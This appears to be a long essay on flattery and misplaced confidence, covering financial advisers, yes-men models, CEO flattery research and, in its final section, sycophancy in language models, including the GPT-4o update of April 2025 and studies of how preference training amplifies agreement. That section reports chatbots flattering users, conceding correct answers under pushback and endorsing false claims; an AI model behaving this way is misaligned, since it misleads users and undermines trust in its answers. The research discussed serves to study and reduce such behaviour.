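Among financially literate people who started out favouring active investing, the more confident were less open to the case for index funds. Confidence did not make people who favoured index funds similarly resistant to the case for active funds. Literacy helped people tell good advice from bad, but extra confidence mostly kept them from correcting a mistaken preference for active investing.

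These results compare different kinds of people, since researchers can't assign financial literacy at random. The participants were also unusually well educated, and they watched a stranger on a screen at MIT or Harvard, a setting that may have made the advice seem more authoritative. A client who has known an adviser for ten years might react differently to disagreement.

### Getting the easy questions right

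Trust takes more than one meeting to build, and an adviser might use the early meetings to earn it. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) report in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* that advisers in the audit did something similar within single meetings, first supporting the client's existing strategy and then recommending something very different.

To study how such trust forms, Agnew and colleagues showed 1,274 Australians videos of two advisers, played by actors, who disagreed on four topics, with one right and the other wrong each time. Two topics were easy (paying off credit-card debt and combining retirement accounts) and two were hard (fund fees and diversification). Participants chose whose advice they would follow on each topic, and learned the right answers only at the end. Each correct choice earned them an entry in a draw for A$50. After the last topic, they compared the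 two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities.

People followed the correct advice 83% of the time, but their opinion of an adviser depended heavily on how the adviser began. Two of the advisers were each right on two of the four topics. People found the one who was right on the easy topics, which came first and last, as trustworthy, competent and professional as an adviser who was right every time. They found the one who was right only on the two hard topics in between less trustworthy than any adviser except those who were always wrong. *First Impressions Matter*, the published version of the research, adds that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

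Clients who can't tell that advice on fund fees is bad have no reason to mark the adviser down for it, which explains part of this. But Agnew and colleagues also found that the order of the advice mattered even when the mix of good and bad advice on easy and hard topics was the same, and failing to notice bad advice would not explain that.

Their explanation comes from a model by Fryer, Harms and Jackson, in which people interpret unclear evidence to fit what they already believe. Suppose a good adviser answers a clear question correctly with probability 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.25. When the client can tell whether an answer is right, a right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 3, and a wrong answer divides them by 3. When the client can't tell, the odds should stay the same, but a biased client counts the answer as right if the adviser already seems good and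 as wrong if the adviser already seems bad.

The table applies this to two advisers with the same record. Each is right on one easy question and wrong on another, with two hard questions in between. The percentages are the client's confidence that the adviser is good.

| After | Right first, unbiased client | Right first, biased client | Wrong first, unbiased client | Wrong first, biased client |
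|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice yet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An easy question | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| A hard question | 75% | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Another hard question | 75% | 96% | 25% | 4% |
| The other easy question | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The unbiased client rightly ends up with her opinion of each adviser unchanged. The biased client ends up 90% sure that one is good and 90% sure that the other is bad. All of this overconfidence comes from advice that the client couldn't evaluate, and more such advice would make it worse.

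In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) fitted the model to data from a new experiment, which used the same kind of videos and also measured what people would pay for each adviser. Almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with the biased version of the model. With only four topics per person, these choices are limited evidence of how any individual thinks.

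Agreeing with clients may win their trust, as these experiments are sometimes taken to show, but the experiments can't separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of being right. More than 90% of people picked the correct advice on debt, so an adviser who agreed with them about debt was nearly always correct. It's reasonable for clients to trust an adviser more after hearing a correct answer, but they go wrong when they let that trust decide what a later, unclear answer means.

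An adviser could exploit this without flattery by starting with questions the client can already answer, such as whether to pay off a credit card, and leaving the expensive recommendation for later. Credentials may help in the same way. The label "Certified Financial Planner" made people about five points more likely to follow an adviser at the first choice, whether or not the advice was good. In a preliminary test, people ranked that real qualification best, followed by two that the researchers had invented.

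Real clients seem to be similarly trusting. Agnew and colleagues cite an Australian regulator's study in which over 80% of people trusted the adviser they had met, although only 5% had received advice that counted as good. (Some of the rest may have been merely mediocre.)

### Advisers who believe their own advice

Financial advisers who give poor advice often seem to believe it themselves. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined Canadian advisers' personal investments and found that they typically invested just as they told their clients to. The advisers traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their net returns were −3% a year, much the same as their clients'.

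CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor’s Personal Investing Performance?*, a summary of a 2017 draft, describes a sample of 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers did slightly worse than their clients before fees and after adjustment for risk (−0.68% against 0.14%).

Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that advisers kept investing the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade. They probably weren't buying bad funds just so they could tell clients "I own this myself".

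Sincere belief could explain the pattern Mullainathan and colleagues found in their audit. An adviser who thinks that good managers beat the market would approve of a client hunting for the next strong sector and would try to talk another client out of index funds. The visitors in the audit could record what advisers recommended, but not whether advisers believed it.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) report in *Costly Financial Advice*, an early draft of the same research, that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But they conclude that differences in advisers' beliefs account for most of the variation in how much advisers earn from clients.

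### Telling the motives apart

An adviser may encourage a client who wants to chase returns to please the client, to benefit personally, or because the adviser mistakenly believes the strategy is sound. All three motives lead to the same advice, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

| If the adviser's motive is | A client with index funds hears | The adviser's own money is in | Replacing commissions with flat fees would |
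|---|---|---|---|
| Pandering | Agreement | Whatever the adviser thinks best | Change little |
| Self-interest | Disagreement | Whatever the adviser thinks best, probably cheaper funds | Improve the advice |
| Sincere error | Disagreement | The same funds as the clients' | Change little |

The audit is evidence against pandering as advisers' main motive, and Canadian advisers' own portfolios are evidence against cynical self-interest as theirs. Pandering may still be common in other markets. According to Agnew and colleagues, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar found advisers recommending unsuitable products and catering to uninformed customers. Schoar and Sun describe that work as a study of Indian life insurance.

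In the American audit, the bias was stronger among brokers than among fiduciary advisers, who have a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Self-interest could explain this difference, but it may also be that people who believe in stock picking are more likely to become brokers.

Changes in the law offer a better test, because they alter the pay of existing advisers. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* notes that Australia banned commissions in 2012 and Britain in 2013. If self-interest was the problem, the same advisers should have started recommending cheaper funds soon afterwards, whereas most would have carried on as before if they believed their own advice. The test would have to follow individual advisers, because a ban also drives some out of the business, and the average quality of advice could improve merely because the worst advisers had left. Ideally, a large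 firm would move a random selection of its advisers to flat fees, then compare their recommendations and personal accounts with those of the other advisers a year or two later.

The motives may also be too closely linked for any such test to separate fully. A firm that depends on commissions can hire people who already believe in active funds, promote the ones who sell most, and have them train new advisers. Every adviser in the firm could then be sincere, even though the fees had determined which beliefs persisted there. Sincerity probably also helps sales, given the confidence heuristic, because advisers who believe in a fund don't have to feign confidence when they recommend it.

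Clients can do less about an adviser's sincere mistakes than about an adviser's self-interest. Asking how advisers earn money helps to expose conflicts of interest, and asking what they own might embarrass those who recommend funds they wouldn't buy themselves. But many of the Canadian advisers could have truthfully answered the second question by saying that they owned the same expensive funds as their clients.

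## Chief executives whose colleagues flatter them

A manager often has to judge a subordinate's work without knowing the right answer. Suppose she asks him to estimate how many people would buy a new product, and then decides not to launch it. Nobody will learn whether he was right, so she can only compare his estimate with her own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that this gives subordinates a reason to report what they think their manager believes. This can happen even when the manager sincerely wants the truth.

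### How the model works

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A manager wants to know some number, such as the demand for a product. Her subordinate can investigate and form an estimate, which is more accurate the harder he works. The manager has a rougher estimate of her own. To encourage him to work, she pays him more the closer his report is to her estimate.

Rewarding a subordinate when his report is close to his boss's own estimate is sensible as long as he has no idea what she thinks. Both are estimating the same quantity, so careful work will usually bring his report closer to her estimate. His best guess at her estimate is also his best guess at the true value, so he reports honestly.

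Brier's squared penalty rewards weather forecasters for honest forecasts because it compares the forecast with the weather. If a manager instead penalises a subordinate by the squared gap between his report and her own opinion, he does best by reporting his forecast of that opinion. When he picks up a hint of what she thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, he will therefore shade his report towards it. He may also spend his time finding out her opinion instead of studying the product.

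An invented example shows how flattery affects a manager's confidence. She believes a product will make money, and her opinions on such questions are right 70% of the time. Her subordinate's investigations are right 80% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of hers. But when his findings contradict her opinion, he sometimes agrees with her anyway. She launches the product if he agrees and drops it if he doesn't.

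| How often he hides a contrary finding | How often he agrees with her | Chance she is right when he agrees | Her confidence if she thinks he is honest | How often her decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 62% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Half the time | 81% | 78% | 90% | 75% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

If a chief executive's opinion has a 70% chance of being right and an honest subordinate's agreement multiplies the odds by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, she can be 90% sure once he agrees. If he always agrees, his agreement is not evidence, but she still ends up 90% sure if she thinks he is honest. If three such subordinates agree and she treats them as independent witnesses, she would be more than 99% sure of an opinion that still has a 70% chance of being right.

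A manager who knew how often he hid contrary findings could lower her confidence to 78% in the second row and be well calibrated again. She would still make worse decisions, because scepticism can't recover the findings he kept to himself. His disagreement, on the other hand, is as informative as an honest subordinate's. It just comes less often. (The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that selects evidence to suit its user's theory.)

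### Why a bigger bonus can make it worse

Suppose a subordinate earns a bonus whenever his report matches the chief executive's opinion. If he tosses a coin, he gets the bonus half the time. If he investigates and reports honestly, he gets it 62% of the time, so the bonus gives him a reason to work. But if he can guess her opinion correctly 90% of the time, reporting his guess earns him the bonus 28 percentage points more often than reporting honestly.

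Those 28 points are worth $280 on average with a $1,000 bonus and $2,800 with a $10,000 bonus. If misleading her bothers him as much as losing $1,000 would, he stays honest with the smaller bonus but becomes a yes-man with the larger one. The larger bonus may not even lead him to investigate more, since he has no use for the results if he plans to repeat her opinion.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. The pressure to conform also tends to centralise decisions, presumably because subordinates' reports are less useful.

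Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that, in theory, an optimally designed contract can avoid this trade-off and get both hard work and truthful reports. In Nyman and Cummins' *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, employees compete for promotion and become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later. The firm may respond by making promotion more valuable, so stronger incentives don't worsen the problem in every model. Prendergast and Topel (1993) warn in *Favoritism in Organizations* that monitoring supervisors' decisions can itself create yes-men.

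A simpler remedy is for the manager to keep her opinion to herself until the subordinate has reported. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) similarly finds that a manager who shares what she knows may weaken a worker's incentives. But one objection, raised on Overcoming Bias, is that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Two suggested reasons are that a boss's own boss will think less of her if her staff disagree with her, and that their agreement displays her authority. These are guesses, but if either is right, some managers have yes-men because they want them, and a cleverly designed contract won't help.

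### Counting compliments to 451 chief executives

Chief executives have unusual power to reward agreement. Their recommendations can get colleagues seats on other companies' boards. Research by James Westphal and Ithai Stern found that managers and directors who flattered chief executives were more likely to receive such recommendations.

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. In January 2001 they sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with sales above $100 million. The final sample was 451, after they excluded those who did not reply, those who left within three years and a few others. They also surveyed people who might have flattered these executives, mostly directors and top managers at other companies, and 3,135 replied.

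The survey asked colleagues about their own flattery, including how often in the past year they had complimented the executive "in a way that slightly exaggerates" his or her insight on a strategic issue, and how often they had expressed agreement they didn't fully feel. On average, colleagues reported giving 3.64 such compliments and overstating their agreement 3.31 times.

Much of this flattery was subtle. One manager told the researchers about praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch and not mentioning to him that the whole industry was recovering at the time.

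The executives' counts of compliments closely matched their colleagues' counts. This is surprising because both groups were recalling a whole year, and the executives counted every compliment about their insight while the colleagues counted only exaggerated ones.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking the executives to rate their strategic judgement and leadership against those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best", and then subtracting the average rating that colleagues gave the same executive from this self-rating. In Moore and Healy's terms, this is closer to overplacement than to overprecision. It isn't strictly a measure of calibration, because it compares self-ratings with other people's opinions and nobody stated a probability.

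Finally, the researchers tracked how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years, using its debt, its range of products, and its spending on areas such as advertising, research and equipment. The table gives the simple correlations.

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flattery and the executive's social status | 0.31 |
| Flattery and the executive's overconfidence | 0.24 |
| Overconfidence and later change in strategy | −0.26 |
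| Flattery and later change in strategy | −0.29 |
| Flattery and colleagues' real opinion of the executive | −0.03 |

Executives with high status, such as those with several board seats and a degree from an elite university, received more flattery. Executives who were flattered more overrated themselves more and changed strategy less. In the statistical model, overconfidence was associated with less change particularly when the company had been doing worse than its competitors, which is when change is most likely to be needed. Companies that changed less performed worse two years later.

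These relationships are modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that, of two executives picked at random, the more flattered one would also be the more overconfident about 58% of the time.

The amount of flattery was almost unrelated to what colleagues privately thought of the executive's ability (last row of the table), which may be the most important result for an executive trying to learn from compliments. This is partly because the survey counted only exaggerated praise. Sincere praise may well be more informative, but an executive can't easily tell the two apart. Some flatterers may also resent the person they flatter. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* describes a later study by Westphal and other colleagues, in which some managers admitted disparaging their chief executive to journalists, and press coverage of those executives tended to be more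 negative.

### Did the flattery cause the overconfidence?

Nobody assigned flattery at random, so overconfident executives might attract flatterers, who can see that praise will be welcome, rather than become overconfident because of them. Park and colleagues had self-assessments from two consecutive years for 313 of the executives, and their results held up when they controlled for earlier overconfidence. They also held up when they controlled for narcissism.

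High-status executives, who received the most flattery, were no more likely than others to seek out lower-status colleagues or appoint them to their boards. This is reasonable evidence against the alternative explanation that executives choose flatterers as company, although they could still choose flatterers of equal status.

Park and colleagues found that flattered executives had heard negative information about their companies about as often as other executives had, so a lack of bad news doesn't seem to explain why they changed course less. They apparently received the bad news and failed to act on it, whereas in Prendergast's model the subordinate distorts the information itself. However, the survey measured how often colleagues passed on bad news, not how frankly they did so.

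Status could also explain part of the pattern, but only a small part. A well-connected executive may attract flattery and feel secure enough to ignore a bad year. The main model includes no direct link from status to change in strategy, but the simple correlation between them is −0.17. Controlling for status weakens the correlation between flattery and change only from −0.29 to about −0.25.

The correlations raise a harder problem for the claim that flattery works through overconfidence. If flattery affected strategy only by making executives overconfident, and overconfidence then affected strategy, the correlation between flattery and change in strategy should be roughly the product of the correlations for those two steps, 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06. The actual correlation is almost five times as large. The calculation is rough, because it ignores measurement error and covers all the companies,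 while the theory concerns those that were doing badly. Still, most of the link doesn't seem to depend on the overconfidence that the survey measured. Flattery may convince executives that the strategy is popular without changing what they think of their own ability, or flattered executives may differ from others in some way that the researchers didn't measure.

There is similar reason to doubt the study's most dramatic number. Park and colleagues estimate that at poorly performing companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery makes the executive 64% more likely to be fired. Flattery is supposed to cause overconfidence, which keeps the executive from changing strategy, which leads to poor results and then dismissal. Effects along such a chain multiply. Even if a change of one standard deviation at each step produced half a standard deviation at the next, only about 6% of the original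 change would remain after all four steps, so it's hard to see how flattery could raise dismissals by 64%.

The link between flattery and unchanged strategies is better supported. The experiments on reasoning left open whether greater confidence makes people less willing to reconsider, since irrelevant high numbers made people surer of their answers but no less willing to try again. Flattered executives seemed less willing to reconsider, although choosing a company strategy is very different from solving a syllogism.

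### Compliments that people see through

Chief executives presumably know that people flatter them, but they may still not discount it enough. Park and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Edward Jones and Roos Vonk, who found that people readily recognise flattery when someone else receives it but are less cynical when they receive it themselves. People who receive a compliment also search their memory for past successes that confirm it, and they usually find some.

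In a 2010 study, Stern and Westphal found that managers often made their flattery harder to detect by first mentioning a political party or religious organisation they shared with the target, or by presenting the flattery as a request for advice. Among poorly performing companies in the 2011 study, flattery was more strongly associated with unchanged strategies when it was more subtle in these ways.

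Even obvious flattery can work. In an experiment described by Medical Economics, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave 55 students a flattering advertisement from a shop. The students had reason to discount the praise, since the shop plainly wanted their business. But they rated the shop more highly after reading the advertisement, both when they had to answer quickly and when the researchers asked again a few days later.

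The researchers' explanation is that people can hold two attitudes at once. According to the abstract published by the American Marketing Association, someone who consciously corrects for flattery still keeps a more favourable implicit attitude, which influences what follows more than the corrected one does.

The flattery worked better on students who had been criticising themselves and less well on those who had been affirming their own worth. If the same is true of executives, they may be most susceptible after a bad year, when they most need to question their strategy. But 55 students reading an advertisement are weak evidence of how executives respond to flattery from colleagues.

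The experiment also measured how much people liked the flatterer, not how highly they thought of themselves. An executive could recognise a compliment as flattery, keep the same opinion of his own judgement, and still recommend the flatterer for a board seat.

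## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and software trained on user approval

Someone who flatters a chief executive learns what works from one person's reactions, whereas the reactions of millions can shape a website or chatbot, even if its developers don't intend it to flatter anyone. The developers record these reactions, nearly all of them quick, such as what people click, how long they stay and which answers get a thumbs-up, then adjust the software to get more of them.

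### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) asked in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* what could go wrong if a platform sincerely wanted to make its users happy but could observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

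In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. (Kleinberg and colleagues label them System 1 and System 2, but don't rely on the psychology behind those terms.) The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one.
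- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.

The expected length of a visit, in items, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its expected value to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the overrun, when the reflective self wants to stop but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. The overrun makes the visit longer and less valuable. If the expected value of a visit falls below zero, the user stays away.

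The table uses invented numbers: v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83% | 15 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tracks only the length of visits would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the hooks change, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

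Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the content had no hooks but held the reflective self's interest for 14 items instead of 10, the visit would be worth 7, but the platform would record 14 items, as it would for the visit worth 1. Hooks sometimes come with better content. If raising the chance of a hook from 0% to 50% also raised the value of an item from 1.5 to 1.7, the visit would be worth 6 instead of 5.

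The model is about time rather than advice, but it applies fairly well to a chatbot whose answers are pleasant and wrong. Its explanation of why users quit applies badly, though. In the model, the user eventually quits because the reflective self knows what a visit is worth, but someone who never discovers that a chatbot's advice was bad has no reason to leave.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

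Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a gap between what users engage with and what they value on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. Users then saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

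Overall, they rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

So for political tweets, what drew engagement differed slightly from what users valued, but for tweets in general the algorithm was slightly better than date order at showing users tweets they valued. The audit captured each timeline at a single moment, and its volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

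As a remedy, Milli and colleagues also tried re-ranking about 20 tweets per person by what that person said they wanted to see, instead of by what they did. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closer to one of these survey answers than to idle scrolling, so it may have the same weakness, which is that people can sincerely say they want to hear more of what they already believe.

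### How preference training works

A chatbot begins as a language model that predicts the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it on example conversations with good answers, which may come from people or from other models. Preference training comes next. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works like this:

1. People read two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
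2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for departing from the original model limits how far the chatbot can change.

The reward model turns choices into scores with a simple rule. If people prefer one answer to another with probability P, the gap between the two scores is ln(P/(1 − P)). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result to work out what happens next. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

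old probability × e^(score/penalty).

This example uses invented numbers. A user says something false, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.4/0.1) = e⁴, or about 55. If the original model agreed with 10% of false statements, its odds of agreeing were 1 to 9. Training raises them to about 55 to 9, so the trained chatbot agrees with about 86% of false statements.

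The strength of the penalty makes a huge difference:

| Penalty | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | How often the chatbot agrees, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

Raters in this example only slightly prefer agreement, but training can make the model almost certain to agree. Training would amplify a slight preference for correction in the same way, so the result depends heavily on which response raters choose more than half the time. If they preferred the correction 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 would cut the rate of agreement from 10% to 0.2%.

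Real answers come in more than two kinds, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. They also show that training has little to amplify when the original model almost never agrees with a falsehood. With the numbers above, a model that agreed once in 1,000 times before training would agree only about 5% of the time afterwards. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up.

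The proposed remedy is the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising. In the example, subtracting 0.4 from the agreeable answer's score keeps the sycophancy rate at 10%. A penalty that applied whether or not the user was right would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper tested five assistants that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

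Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences were responsible, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. If agreement adds 6 points, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time, and the training in the example would raise the chatbot's rate of agreement from 10% to about 55% instead of 86%.

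Well-written flattery was more of a problem. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, generated thousands of answers that agreed with it and kept the most convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so when they chose the flattering answer it was because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because they felt flattered.

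Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds fell when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so something earlier must have contributed.

Newer research makes the preference for agreement look more reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded how much answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

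| Preference data | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd-workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, almost the same as in the invented example, and 52% of the time in the third. The preference was often largest where the user deserved agreement, but plainly wrong moral claims were a worrying exception. For those claims, the chosen answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than its rival 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, it was less agreeable 2 points more often. The raters and their instructions evidently matter a lot, and a developer can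 choose both.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation more directly. They took three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. The first measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back, and the second how often it sides with the user's stated opinion. The third covers personal advice, such as whether the model validates a user whom other people judged to be in the wrong. The table averages the results across the three families.

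| Test | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons right answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training started. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came in one model's final training stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check and did not use human approval. During that stage, the model's rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 82% to 94%.

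Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that efforts to prevent it should cover all of training, starting with the choice of data for text prediction and example answers. That seems right for these small models, but the implications for ChatGPT are less clear, because the small models' developers trained them on fixed sets of comparisons, not on a continuing stream of customer reactions. Example answers can also come from older models that have had preference training, in which case approval would have shaped those answers indirectly.

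These findings are consistent with the formula, which describes what happens if raters favour agreement and training optimises strongly for their ratings. Four of the nine results were increases, which suggests that one or both conditions are often not met.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

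OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

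The formula shows how easily this could happen, even if nobody decided to reward flattery. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal favours corrections by 0.1, the thumbs ratings favour agreement by 0.4, and the penalty is 0.1. If the thumbs ratings get 10% of the weight, the combined reward still slightly favours corrections, and a 10% rate of agreement falls to about 6%. With 30% of the weight on thumbs ratings, the rate instead rises to about 15%, and with half the weight it rises to 33%.

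Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of chat quality and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests the company used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

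The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same signals used in training. If a chatbot has learned to win approval with flattery, a test that measures approval will make it look like an improvement. A firm would have the same difficulty if it checked for yes-men by asking managers how much they liked their subordinates. The testers' unease was weaker evidence by most standards, since it rested on a few people's impressions, but it was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether customers were pleased.

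OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "likely" amplified the shift, but neither account gives figures or reports retraining the model without the ratings. OpenAI also defends the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It had seen cases where stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found some evidence of one in a test of 14 models, where placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

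OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try updates early and publish fuller notes on each one. It planned to let users choose from several personalities.

OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of after a week, as in the potato-chip model. It would help less with flattery that people never recognize, because someone can stay satisfied for years with advice they can't check.

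### What training does to a model's own confidence

Sycophancy changes which answer the user gets. Training also changes how confident the model is in that answer, and the evidence that this does harm is fairly consistent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models, each before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured confidence directly from the probabilities each model assigned to the options.

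They measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence, as in a reliability table, and taking a weighted average of each group's gap between confidence and accuracy. The results below are averages over the six models.

| | Original model | Trained, without chat format | Trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| Average calibration gap | 6 points | 19 points | 22 points |
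| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

The trained models answered more questions correctly but got worse Brier scores, because their confidence had become a much weaker indicator of whether an answer was correct. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or percentages didn't remove the difference.

This comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from approval, because the training includes example answers as well as preferences. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite one study that points to preferences as a cause. In that study, Leng and colleagues found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, much as customers in the laboratory paid more attention to confident advisers.

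But models can become overconfident without being trained on user approval. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training on mathematics problems with checkable answers also increases overconfidence. One likely reason is the way developers grade answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting doubt, so it should always guess.

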